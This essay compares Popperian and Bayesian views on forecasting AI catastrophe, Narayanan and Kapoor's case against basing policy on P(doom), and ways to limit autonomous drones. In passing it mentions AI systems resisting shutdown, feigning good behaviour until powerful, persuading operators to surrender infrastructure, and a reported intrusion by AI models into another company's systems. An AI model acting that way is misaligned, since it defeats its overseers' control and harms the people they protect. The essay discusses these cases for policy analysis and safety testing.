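Masrani and Chugg object most to the way Toby Ord's book The Precipice mixes estimates based on belief with estimates based on data. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at about 1 in 10, lists it alongside a figure of about 1 in a million for asteroids, and puts the total from all causes at about 1 in 6. Chugg says that astronomers have counts of asteroids and physical explanations of how they move, while no good statistical model exists for geopolitics or AI. Masrani thinks the two kinds of figure are so different that they shouldn't both be called "probability". He doesn't mind people rating the strength of their beliefs from one to ten, as patients do for their doctors,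 as long as nobody combines the ratings with asteroid counts in a calculation.

In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani makes fun of the starting point of Ord's estimate, which is the expert community's view that AI has roughly a one in two chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within a century. Masrani imagines replying that he is an expert too, and that he puts the chance at 0.00001%. A third expert then claims that the true chance is over a thousand times greater than one half, which is impossible for a probability. Nobody learns anything from the exchange, because the experts offer numbers instead of arguments. Masrani's rule is that data, real or simulated, must constrain a number before we can learn anything from it beyond how confident the speaker feels.

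He is right that a number alone can't settle a dispute, and that readers who see two figures in one table will tend to trust them equally. Adding the figures makes this worse. Adding an asteroid risk of 1 in a million to an AI risk of 10% gives 10.0001%, which looks precise but is no more reliable than the 10%.

Even if we keep the two kinds of figure apart, we still need to compare them. A government may have to split one budget between tracking asteroids and securing armed drones. Shapira said that the chance of nuclear war this century might be 1%, 5% or 90%, but he was confident that it was more than ten times the chance of a large asteroid impact. So we can be confident in a comparison even when one of the numbers is very uncertain. A scale from one to ten would be a poor substitute for probabilities, because a risk of 1 in 100 and a risk of 1 in a million would probably both get a one.

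This complaint is also in tension with the attack on induction. If observed cases never support conclusions about unobserved ones, then past trials of a malaria net don't support an estimate of how many lives the nets will save next year, and estimates based on data lose their special status. Critical rationalists can reply that a statistical model is also a conjecture, but one that has passed tests it could have failed, whereas nobody has tested a model of machine takeovers. I think this reply works, but people who believe in induction can make the same argument. The complaint about mixing numbers is therefore stronger on its own than as part of Popper's whole philosophy.

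### Criticizing explanations instead of weighting them

Shapira described his mind as a community of weighted hypotheses that together make every prediction. Chugg asked how that would help an engineer design a satellite. He said engineers rely on general relativity rather than a weighted average of theories of physics, even though they know it is wrong in some way because it conflicts with quantum mechanics. Masrani added that engineers need both theories, so evidence for one shouldn't take probability away from the other, as it would if they were rival hypotheses.

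Shapira answered that he was over 99% confident in the predictions that mattered for the satellite. This seems a good answer, because a theory can be false as a complete account of the universe and still predict a satellite's position to within a meter. But it assigns the probability to the prediction instead of the theory, and Chugg could fairly say that the prediction came from the theory.

Critical rationalists judge theories by how well they explain. Deutsch's test is whether an explanation is hard to vary. In Greek myth the sun crosses the sky because the god Helios drives it in a chariot, but a storyteller could replace Helios with six gods, or the chariot with another vehicle, and account for the sunrise just as well. In the modern explanation the Earth is a tilted, spinning ball that goes around the sun, and replacing the ball with a cube would make the predicted sunrises wrong.

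Masrani thinks many stories about superintelligence fail this test because the storyteller can answer any proposed defense by giving the machine another power. He admits that being hard to vary is a matter of degree and that the test rarely persuades other people, but he finds it useful for checking his own ideas. A forecaster can also use it to check her explanation, which is too easy to vary if she would expect a takeover regardless of how AI systems behaved in tests.

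Bayes' rule also has no role in inventing explanations. No amount of updating on Newton's theory would have produced Einstein's, because someone had to think of relativity first. Brett Hall, another follower of Popper and Deutsch, argued in a 2025 talk that both those who fear superintelligence and those who want to build it faster miss this, because they assume that machines will create knowledge by some form of Bayesian reasoning. If Hall is right, one common picture of superintelligence is mistaken. But an AI system could control a fleet of armed drones without making any discovery on the scale of relativity, so his argument is much less reassuring about robots than about machines that transform science.

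### Where Masrani, Chugg and Shapira lost each other

The three men spoke for about three hours, shortly before the American presidential election. Shapira said that a new poll might move him from slightly favoring Kamala Harris to slightly favoring Donald Trump, but he wouldn't call this changing his mind, because he had considered both outcomes possible all along. Masrani said that he does change his mind, because he drops a hypothesis entirely once the evidence against it is strong enough, and revives it only if he finds a new reason to. They spent several minutes trying to work out whether this differed from "updating".

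Shapira then offered Masrani and Chugg a hypothetical bet in which they would risk $10 to win $1,000 and could back either candidate. Chugg was willing, and Masrani had no real objection. Shapira thought this showed that they were approximating expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If each candidate had a 50% chance of winning, the bet would be worth 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $10, or $495. Masrani replied that people who calculate this way usually multiply made-up numbers together and add up the results to get another made-up number, so they might as well make up the answer directly.

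The bet proves less than Shapira suggested. It favors anyone who gives their candidate more than about a 1% chance, so being willing to take either side shows only that someone thinks each candidate has between a 1% and a 99% chance. Chugg accepted that he would eventually refuse if Shapira kept reducing the $1,000, and that people could call the result an expected value, but he thought it was misleading to use the same term for what statisticians calculate from data. Masrani did accept numbers for the election, because polls sample a real population. When Shapira pointed out that pollsters' models are full of judgment calls, Masrani agreed and called it a huge problem.

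They disagreed most sharply about prediction markets. Shapira said that events priced at 70% on Manifold had happened about 68% of the time, even though many of the questions had no data set behind them. Masrani said this held only over short periods, perhaps a year. Shapira thought this conceded nearly everything, but Masrani denied that it conceded anything, since the near future often resembles the present and anyone can look accurate on easy questions. He would rather have a few mechanics explain what is wrong with his car than average the opinions of 330 million people. Chugg added that a price of 50% may only mean that half the traders believe 25% and the other half 75%.

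Chugg later called betting the biggest challenge to Popper's view. He said he would start to doubt his position if forecasters' accuracy kept rising, to 70%, 80% or 85%. Shapira objected that some events are too chaotic for anyone to predict that accurately, and that the right test was calibration. A forecaster who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but right only half the time. Shapira considered this a success because the forecaster had reported her uncertainty correctly, while Chugg thought it showed that the probability conveyed no information. They ran out of time before settling what would count as evidence.

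A simpler example from Shapira shows the difference better. A drunk friend at a party tosses an ordinary-looking coin ten times, gets an unremarkable mix of heads and tails, and announces that the coin will always produce exactly that sequence. Masrani said he would toss it again. When Shapira ruled that out, Masrani and Chugg both said the claim was implausible because they couldn't see how a coin or a thumb could do such a thing. Shapira agreed, and put the chance that the coin was fair at 97%. Chugg observed that all three had given reasons and only Shapira had added a number.

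The number is useful here, however. Suppose the other 3% covers trick coins that repeat a fixed sequence of ten tosses, with all 1,024 possible sequences equally likely. The first ten tosses leave the chance of a trick coin at 3%, because any sequence was as likely from a trick coin as from a fair one. If the next ten tosses repeat the sequence, the odds are multiplied by 1,024, and the chance of a trick coin rises to about 97%. This is why a theory invented to fit the data gains no support from fitting it, and why a repeat would be strong evidence of a trick coin. Masrani's advice to toss again is still the best available for the coin at the party, but nobody can repeat an experiment that ends in human extinction.

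Shapira kept returning to Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian reasoning that considers every computer program that could have produced the observations and gives more weight to the shorter ones. No real computer could carry it out, but he saw it as the ideal that good reasoning approximates. Masrani said it applies only to people who already accept that a single number can represent a degree of belief, which he did not. The Dutch book argument rests on a similar assumption about betting prices. At the end Shapira proposed a compromise in which Solomonoff induction would be the ideal and Popper's method the best way for human brains to approach it. Masrani refused because Popper had developed his philosophy in opposition to every kind of induction.

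### From universal theories to dated events

Much of Popper's case concerns universal theories, such as a law of physics that applies everywhere and always. If a law had an independent 99% chance of holding in each of 1,000 cases, it would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of holding in all of them, and with more cases the chance would approach zero. Popper argued that universal laws have a probability of zero for this sort of reason. Bayesians deny that the cases are independent. But "machines will kill more than a million people in a single year before 2040" predicts an event by a certain date, so it could have a substantial probability even if Popper is right about universal laws.

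But people who estimate the chance of an unprecedented event usually rely on general theories. Suppose a forecaster considers two theories of how very capable AI systems will behave. If such systems tend to seek power, she thinks the chance of a million deaths is 40%. If they tend to do what their designers intended, she thinks it is 1%. She gives the first theory a 20% chance of being true and the second 80%, so her estimate is

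0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 1% = 8.8%

If she gave each theory 50%, the answer would be 20.5%. The Popperian criticism does apply here, because nobody has a record of such systems from which to set these weights, and both theories could be false. A critical rationalist would tell her to stop adjusting the weights and ask what each theory forbids. If the first implies that systems of a certain kind will try to prevent their own shutdown, researchers can build one in a sealed laboratory and see whether it does. If it clearly didn't, that would count heavily against the theory, at least for that kind of system.

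A Bayesian would want the same experiment and would use the result to change the weights. Until the result is in, the Bayesian will say 8.8%, while the critical rationalist will say that there are two untested theories and explain what is wrong with each. If the government has to decide this year whether to buy the drones, it may find the 8.8% easier to use, but it would be unwise to rely on that figure without knowing about the two theories.

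### What to do about dangerous robots

In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani sets out a way of making decisions without probabilities:

1. Think of possible actions, and of arguments that each will have good consequences.
2. Criticize each action as severely as possible, and ask other people to do the same.
3. Repeat both steps, for longer if the decision is more important.
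4. Choose the action that best survives, and keep going if there is more than one.

Masrani uses it to answer an example from Scott Alexander, in which NASA tells the president that a flying saucer will land within a day. Alexander says that a president who alerts the military but not banana plantations must think an attack more likely than a request for bananas. Masrani says the president simply thinks of several actions and criticizes them. Alerting the plantations would accomplish nothing, so he drops the idea without asking his advisers. He might alert the military, then call his Israeli allies only if things got worse.

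An army worried about its armed drones could do the same. Someone suggests a radio signal that shuts them all down. A critic says an enemy could jam it, so someone else suggests drones that land unless they keep receiving a signal. Another critic points out that jamming would then ground the whole fleet in a battle, and the army considers limiting how far each drone can fly. They do this without estimating the chance of a disaster, and they find options they would have missed if they had only asked whether to buy the drones. Masrani thinks finding such options is the main advantage of his method. When a friend asked whether to quit his job, Masrani suggested part-time work or a leave of absence instead of weighing quitting against staying.

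The method can also lead to strong precautions. In the same letter, Masrani wrote that he cared about the risks of unaligned AI and thought people should act on them. He had first decided to do nothing, but Alexander, Yudkowsky and others had successfully criticized that decision. By the 2024 debate he was calling fears of superintelligence science fiction, though he still regarded autonomous weapons as a huge problem. He also invited Shapira to take him through the argument from the beginning, in case he had missed something.

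But criticism often reintroduces likelihoods. The objection that an enemy could jam the signal, for example, is much weaker if the enemy has no jammers. The method also offers little guidance on how much to spend. The army might agree that limiting the drones' range survives criticism and still not know whether to pay $1 million or $100 million for it. Masrani admits that his method has vague terms and leads to a regress, since every criticism can itself be criticized. The army may also have to decide before criticism has ruled out all but one option.

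A harder problem is that people can learn from their errors only if they survive them. Popper answered that humans can let their theories die in their place, by criticizing a plan before anyone acts on it. This works only for dangers somebody has thought of. For other dangers, a critical rationalist would want to keep mistakes small and reversible, for example by testing ten drones before buying ten thousand.

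### Ngo's objection

In *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo agrees with much of Popper but rejects Bayesianism for a different reason. Bayesians assign credences to propositions that are either true or false, while Ngo thinks most interesting claims are true to some degree, or in some senses and not others. If someone asks whether there is water in the refrigerator, "yes, in the cells of the eggplant" is technically true but useless to a thirsty person. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, but it seems to imply that every point on the surface is equally far from the center, which would mean there were no mountains.

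Ngo concludes that people should reason with whole models and ask how close each one is to the truth. A model of the Earth as a sphere is closer than a model of it as flat, although both are wrong. Bayesians measure evidence in bits, where one bit rules out half the possibilities. Ngo thinks this is a sensible way to describe guessing a stranger's name, but hopeless for physics. He argues that if every physicist with a doctorate had contributed one usable bit toward uniting general relativity with quantum mechanics, they would have finished long ago. Physicists mostly work on building models that nobody has thought of yet.

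Claims about catastrophe have the same vagueness. Suppose an AI system chooses every target for an army's drones, and officers approve each choice within a few seconds without checking it. The sentence "The machines have taken control of the weapons" is then partly true, and a credence of 30% in it is hard to interpret. One critic of the essay replied that such sentences are ambiguous, not partly true, and that Bayesians can handle them by stating which meaning they intend. This is usually enough for forecasting questions. For example, whether drones will kill 50 people has a fairly clear answer even when it is unclear who controls them.

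Ngo thinks that Popper and Deutsch discard too much, especially induction. He would keep Bayesian reasoning for cases where people have already constructed all the relevant hypotheses, exactly one of them is true, and they only need to decide which. Bets and prediction markets often come close to this, but superintelligence doesn't. He thinks nobody should be very confident about superintelligence, because nobody has a sophisticated model of it. He also wants a principled way to separate credences based on rigorous models from those based on vague speculation. Masrani and Chugg want much the same separation, but Ngo would still let people bet on both kinds of credence.

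## The objection that these numbers cannot justify public policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to governments basing policy on these numbers. They think a government that restricts people because of a forecast owes those people an explanation, and that nobody can currently give one. They are happy for academics to forecast human extinction from AI, by robots or other means, and for companies to use the forecasts. They also don't share the Popperians' objection to probabilities for unique events, and say they largely agree with Scott Alexander on that question.

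Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". They point out that if they announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, nobody would act on it without asking for evidence. Someone who gives odds on a horse race needn't explain them, because listeners are free to ignore them, but people aren't free to ignore a law. Their main example is a ban on open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. Many people and companies benefit from these models, and the government would have to explain to them why a speculative future risk is reason enough to give the models up.

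### Past cases, theory and judgment

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways for a forecaster to convince a skeptic. One is to count past cases, as a car insurer does. Insurers who use different sets of drivers might get risk estimates that differ by about 20%, which is close enough to run a business. Political events are harder to match with earlier ones. In 2015 no country had left the euro, but the psychologist and forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock suggested comparing a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Extinction caused by AI has much less in common with any past event. Forecasters have compared it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor say none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

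A forecaster can also reason from a theory. In one of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can be this precise because he has worked out that the man is looking for a jewel inside one of six busts of Napoleon, and the only thing Holmes doesn't know is which one. Similarly, forecasters can use the laws of motion to estimate the chance of an asteroid impact. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far shakier than asteroid physics, and even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people could control the system.

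The only remaining basis for an estimate is judgment. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, a fairly worried AI expert's probability of extinction was at least 100 times that of a fairly relaxed superforecaster. The forecasters' written reasons didn't reassure Narayanan and Kapoor either. Some imagined an AI system that talks its operators into handing over critical infrastructure, or one that cools the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kills everyone. Others thought AI would look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they think anyone could do it equally well. They also argue that a forecaster can't appeal to her record, because success with ordinary questions would reveal little about whether she exaggerates rare dangers.

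The critics concede that the lack of comparable cases is a matter of degree. This implies that forecasts become too unreliable for policy somewhere between car accidents and extinction, but the critics don't say where. They also go too far in dismissing every comparison, since some are more informative than others. But Freitas-Groff's priors ranged so widely that a minister who wanted to ban a product would find it hard to defend any one of them to its makers.

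### Why the estimates might be too high

Narayanan and Kapoor note that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that colleagues then reinforce this belief. Anyone who thinks a technology is that powerful can reasonably fear that it will do great harm. They add that a high P(doom) has become a way for people who work on AI safety to show commitment to the cause. They also suspect that worried people are more likely to take up forecasting, since forecasters overlap heavily with effective altruists.

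If election forecasters all favored incumbents, a few elections would expose the bias. Extinction forecasts can't be checked this way, so forecasters may keep the views they started with. Averaging their estimates doesn't remove a bias that most of them share. Forecasters who earn money by predicting each other's answers can now start from the tournament's published medians, so future estimates may converge without new evidence.

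These are plausible reasons for bias, but nobody has measured how large the bias is. The tournament offers some support, because the experts had closer ties to effective altruism than the superforecasters did and gave much higher estimates. But the superforecasters' weaker ties are evidence against the claim about forecasters.

The same worry came up in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10% became news. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists hardly asked where the figure came from, because they assumed people who build AI must know best. But those people also have careers and shares that depend on AI, which might lead them to play down the danger.

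Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that estimates might also be too low, but decline to discuss that possibility. They explain that people are using high estimates to argue for restrictions, so those people must show that their estimates aren't inflated. They would want to examine low estimates just as closely if anyone used them to justify restricting freedom. This rule determines who has to make the case, but it doesn't help an official who wants to know how large the risk is, because she needs to know about errors in both directions.

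### What they proposed in 2025 and 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a risk speculative if further research might show that it is zero. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements settled whether it would. They think catastrophic misalignment is speculative in this sense but nuclear war isn't, because no amount of observation now is likely to settle whether a nuclear war will happen.

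In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor illustrate their doubts about misalignment with a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, long before anyone trusted such a machine with important decisions. They take seriously the possibility that a system might behave well only until it has enough power, but regard this as an engineering problem that tests and other AI systems can help to solve.

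Since they expect experts to keep disagreeing, they want governments to choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the main assumptions behind them are wrong. Their examples include early warning systems, mandatory reporting of AI accidents, legal protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. They oppose nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit how many organizations can get powerful AI. They think licensing requirements and bans on open models would be hard to enforce, and that if everyone had to rely on a few models, an attacker who found one flaw could exploit it everywhere.

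Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think compromise between the two camps is unlikely to work, because a policy that helps to contain a superintelligence can make the dangers of ordinary AI worse, and vice versa. They discuss again the difficulty of finding a middle ground in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025).

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, treats restrictions as a matter of degree. It is a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify unusual government powers. The paper calls an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened yet, restricts people other than those who would do the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these conditions apply, the stronger the justification has to be.

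On this scale, they consider American export controls on computer chips modest, and they allow that precaution is sometimes right. But they fear that small restrictions will lead to larger ones. They cite encryption software, which the American government once restricted because criminals could use it. Courts and officials later lifted the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. They also admit that the federal government has done little to build up the defenses they prefer, which require many agencies to cooperate.

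Narayanan has since written, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that their framework is correct unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. People who give high estimates of catastrophe often expect such a discontinuity. An official choosing between the two camps therefore still needs some idea of how likely it is.

### Replies in defense of the numbers

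Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, replied that everyone makes claims about the future, including Narayanan and Kapoor when they discuss what to do if the risk is "negligible". Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, was wrong to call herself an optimist with a P(doom) of 15%, because that was about a thousand times too high for an optimist. This implies a limit of about 0.015%, so they seem to have a rough scale in mind.

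Hickman's best example is the war in Ukraine. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade before 2023. Over the next two months, one magazine said it probably wouldn't, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and a broadcaster published an article saying it would not happen. The Metaculus forecast rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on February 11. Russia invaded on February 24. The forecasts gave officials a clearer warning than the articles did, but forecasters could watch troop movements and learned the answer within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasting for questions of this kind.

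She also thinks that forecasting helps officials identify warning signs. She imagines a skeptic who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, and a worried person who puts it at 10%. Both would become more worried if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The skeptic gives such an attack a 1% chance, and if it happened he would raise his estimate of the extinction risk to one in a thousand. The worried person, who gives the attack an 80% chance, would move only to 10.2%.

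The skeptic's figures are inconsistent, though. If he gives an attack a 1% chance, and extinction a 1 in 1,000 chance after one, then he gives the two together a chance of

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. That is ten times his estimate for extinction by any route. To be consistent, he could rise to 1 in 10,000 at most. The mistake supports Hickman's case in one way, because nobody could have found it if she had written only that he was "rather unworried" and would become "more worried".

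A minister who says "3%" instead of "unlikely" communicates the risk more clearly, but this doesn't give a company whose product is banned any more reason to accept the law as legitimate.

Another reply concerns Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. He added that if policies should be helpful even when the risk is negligible, they should also be helpful when it is high. He is right that their claim rests on judgment, which they reject when forecasters rely on it. They could drop the claim and keep most of their argument, though, because they think the government should leave people alone unless it can justify a restriction.

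The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* attacks the idea of a speculative risk. The project's forecasters expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, so they have a strong stake in the dispute. They point out that estimates of nuclear war also vary a lot. A quarter of Metaculus forecasters put the chance of one before 2050 below 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%. Two skilled groups disagreed by a factor of ten about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that AI will erode social trust, which nobody has modeled precisely either, so they can't dismiss misalignment merely for lacking a model.

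The project's forecasters compare the dispute with early March 2020, when some people expected the new coronavirus to keep spreading and others thought this assumed too much. Waiting for certainty proved to be a mistake. The forecasters suggest that deep uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as if there were none, though they admit that other scares came to nothing, such as the one about Halley's Comet in 1910. The comparison with 2020 is weaker than they suppose, because people then had earlier pandemics and daily case counts to draw on.

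### How much a larger stake should lower the bar

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) places the burden of proof on those who would dismiss the risk. His article *Big Bang, Low Bar* criticizes a *Nature* editorial that called talk of existential risk from AI fearmongering. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it, so someone who wants to set aside the risk of extinction must be extremely sure that it won't happen.

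Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The evening before, engineers had warned that the cold could damage rubber seals in the booster rockets, but managers overruled them. According to the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate, the managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. There had been no large trials to settle the question. Price concludes that officials often have to work with rough expert judgments, because delaying a decision is also a choice with consequences.

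He takes his standard from commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, a risk of roughly 1 in 10 million per flight. He suggests this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from technology that could kill everyone. Airlines can show that they meet the limit because they have made hundreds of millions of flights, but nobody could build up a similar record for a technology that might kill everyone the first time it failed.

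Price borrows a comparison between emergency rooms and criminal courts from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms admit many people whose chest pain turns out to be harmless, because missing a heart attack is much worse than admitting a healthy patient. Criminal courts let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. Price thinks the risk of extinction calls for the caution of an emergency room. Narayanan and Kapoor would treat a restriction on AI more like a conviction, which takes away someone's freedom and needs proof.

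Both views can be right if they concern different actions. Price argues for taking the risk seriously, and a government can do that by paying for research and tests, which Narayanan and Kapoor support. Testing whether an AI system resists shutdown restricts few people's freedom. The two views conflict over measures such as bans and licenses, and Price doesn't say how much evidence would be enough to justify them.

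### Expected deaths

Price's principle has a simple mathematical version, which uses expected value. For deaths from a single catastrophe,

expected deaths = probability × number of deaths

With 8 billion people alive, a 1% risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% risk means 800,000. These figures are useful for comparing policies, but they are not predictions, because a 1% risk means a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that everyone does.

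Suppose a policy would cut the risk by a tenth, and the government is willing to spend $10 million for each expected death it prevents.

| Risk of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected deaths the policy prevents | Most the policy could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 8 million | $80 trillion |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 80,000 | $800 billion |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | 0.8 | $8 million |

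If the risk were 1%, the policy would be worth more than half of everything the world produces in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor say ungrounded estimates are dangerous because even 1% seems to justify stopping AI development. But the policy would still be worth $800 billion if the risk were a hundred times smaller, so doubting the 1% estimate does not by itself remove the case for large spending.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion with an economic model. In the model, a planner who cares about everyone's welfare weighs faster growth against the risk that AI takes over and humanity dies out. The planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk, and might prefer not to build the technology if some risk always remained. This can change if welfare rises without limit as people get richer. The model shows how to respond to a risk of a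 given size, but it can't establish that the risk exists.

All this assumes that the policy works. If a law might cut the risk by a tenth but might also raise it by a tenth, the chance that it backfires matters more than the original estimate. At a 1% risk, a law with a 60% chance of working would save

0.6 × 8 million − 0.4 × 8 million = 1.6 million

expected lives. With a 40% chance of working, it would cost 1.6 million. At a 0.01% risk, the answers are 16,000 saved or 16,000 lost. So even if everyone agreed on the probability of extinction, they could still disagree about whether to pass the law. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay of 2025 makes this point when it says that the effects of AI policies are uncertain in direction as well as in size.

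A published P(doom) is also hard to use in the calculation, because someone who says 5% may already be assuming that governments will pass the law in question. One reader of the 2024 essay noted that scientists can calculate the risk from an asteroid assuming nobody tries to deflect it, then estimate how much a deflection mission would help. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway to sell them.

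### Pascal's mugging at 1%, 0.01% and one in a billion

Narayanan and Kapoor fear that expected-value calculations can make any sacrifice seem justified. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternity in hell is reason enough to believe in God. Some people count everyone who might ever be born among the victims of extinction, which makes the loss so large that hardly any probability is small enough to ignore.

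The same trouble can arise without infinities, in a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Even if Pascal thinks there is only one chance in a quadrillion that the man can deliver, his expected gain is 1,000 happy days, which is worth more than the wallet. If Pascal lowers the probability, the mugger can promise more, so anyone who reasons this way would give his wallet to any stranger who promised enough.

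Philosophers have suggested several solutions. One is to limit how good or bad any outcome can be. Another is to assign lower probabilities to larger promises, on the grounds that someone who promises a million times more is at least a million times less likely to deliver it.

A 1% risk of extinction doesn't have this structure. People insure themselves against dangers of that size, and the 8 billion people at stake already exist, so no speaker can increase their number to win an argument. Governments also act on risks of 0.01% and lower. They pay astronomers to look for asteroids a kilometer wide, although the chance of one hitting in a given decade is only about 1 in 60,000. Space shuttle managers wanted a risk of 0.001% to protect seven people.

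At one in a billion, the answer depends on whom we count. If we count only people alive today, the policy in the table is worth up to $8 million, which is a sensible amount to spend and hardly a case of Pascal's mugging. If we count a quadrillion future people, the expected loss becomes a million lives, and it grows with the number of future people we assume. Nobody could tell a risk of one in a billion from one in a trillion, or know which laws would reduce it. Ord and colleagues showed that a forecaster who claims such a low risk should worry more about errors in her argument than about the figure itself.

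Price answers the comparison with Pascal's mugging by noting that the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are far from tiny. Yudkowsky likewise thinks the risk is high, so his case doesn't depend on multiplying a tiny number by a huge one. But a mugger could also claim to have a 1% chance of delivering. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the estimates have no grounds, stating a risk of 1% doesn't show that the risk is that high. Their disagreement with Price is therefore really about the evidence for the figure, which the comparison with Pascal's mugging doesn't help to settle.

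### Limits on autonomous weapons without an agreed number

Suppose an army wants to buy 10,000 drones that can find and attack people without an operator's approval. Its advisers' estimates of the chance that these drones will kill a million people range from one in a million to 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their 2025 essay, but the army can still apply their principles, along with two other approaches that don't require an agreed estimate.

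Measures that would help at any of the estimated probabilities include a secure record of every attack, compulsory reports of mistaken targets, protection for engineers who report faults, and better defenses against drones at stadiums and power stations. These would be useful even if a catastrophe were impossible, because drones sometimes hit the wrong people and terrorists can already buy them. The army could adopt all these measures and still buy the drones.

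It would be harder to decide whether an operator must approve each attack. Suppose this rule would cost $2 billion and would prevent half of such catastrophes. If the government again values each life at $10 million, a million deaths would be a loss of $10 trillion, and the rule is worth its cost if the risk is above

$2 billion ÷ ($10 trillion × 0.5) = 0.04%

Some of the advisers put the risk below 0.04% and others put it far above. If the army adopts only the measures that everyone supports, it will leave out the approval rule, and so act as if the risk is below 0.04%.

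A precautionary policy would ban the drones until someone shows that they are safe. Nolan (2025) reports in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI* that the signatories of a public statement want AI laboratories to stop pursuing superintelligence. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, they call for a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. They don't need to agree on a probability of catastrophe to support this. The government could likewise require drone operators to approve every attack until independent testers agree that the machines are reliable.

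Precaution can also support keeping the drones. A general might say that giving them up is the reckless choice, because an enemy who has them could win the war. However, Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to precaution is weaker here than for open AI models, because a government that limits its own army is mostly restricting itself and can do so through an ordinary vote on the defense budget. Their objection would be stronger if the government also banned civilians from building or programming drones.

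The army could instead buy the drones and agree in advance on what would make it stop using them. For example, it could ground the whole fleet if any drone attacked outside its assigned area during an exercise or kept flying after a shutdown command. Two advisers could both accept this rule because they disagree about how likely such a failure is. If grounding the fleet would cost $500 million, an adviser who thinks a failure has a 2% chance would put the rule's expected cost at $10 million. An adviser who thinks the chance is 50% would put it at $250 million, but she would consider the money well spent.

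The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* links warning levels for loss of control over AI to documented events. The levels run from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental breakdown of control). The events include the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI models into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software.

Triggers work best when small failures come before large ones. If the army ran 1,000 shutdown drills without a failure, it could be fairly confident that the failure rate in those conditions was below 0.3%, because a rate that high would produce a perfect record only about 5% of the time. But the drills wouldn't show what happens if an enemy takes over the software. In its own 2025 exercises, the institute found that monitoring and response lag well behind what AI systems can do. Growiec and Prettner argue that people won't be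 able to learn by trial and error with superintelligence, because they must get its goals right before it takes control. If so, a trigger might come too late.

The army could combine the three approaches by buying 100 of the drones at first, recording every flight and keeping operators in charge until the drills are complete. The advisers would still have to decide how many successful drills are enough, and those who think a catastrophe is likely will ask for more.

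## Can anyone show skill at forecasting rare catastrophes?

If an army's advisers disagree about how dangerous its drones are, their past forecasts may not show whose estimate to trust. People already choose between election forecasters by their records, but most forecasting records consist of questions about fairly ordinary events. An adviser could do very well on those without being able to tell a 1 in 100 chance of disaster from a 1 in 100,000 chance.

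### Grading a forecast

Suppose an adviser gives a 10% chance that drones will kill at least 50 people at a public event next year. When the year is over, the outcome counts as 1 if the attack happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

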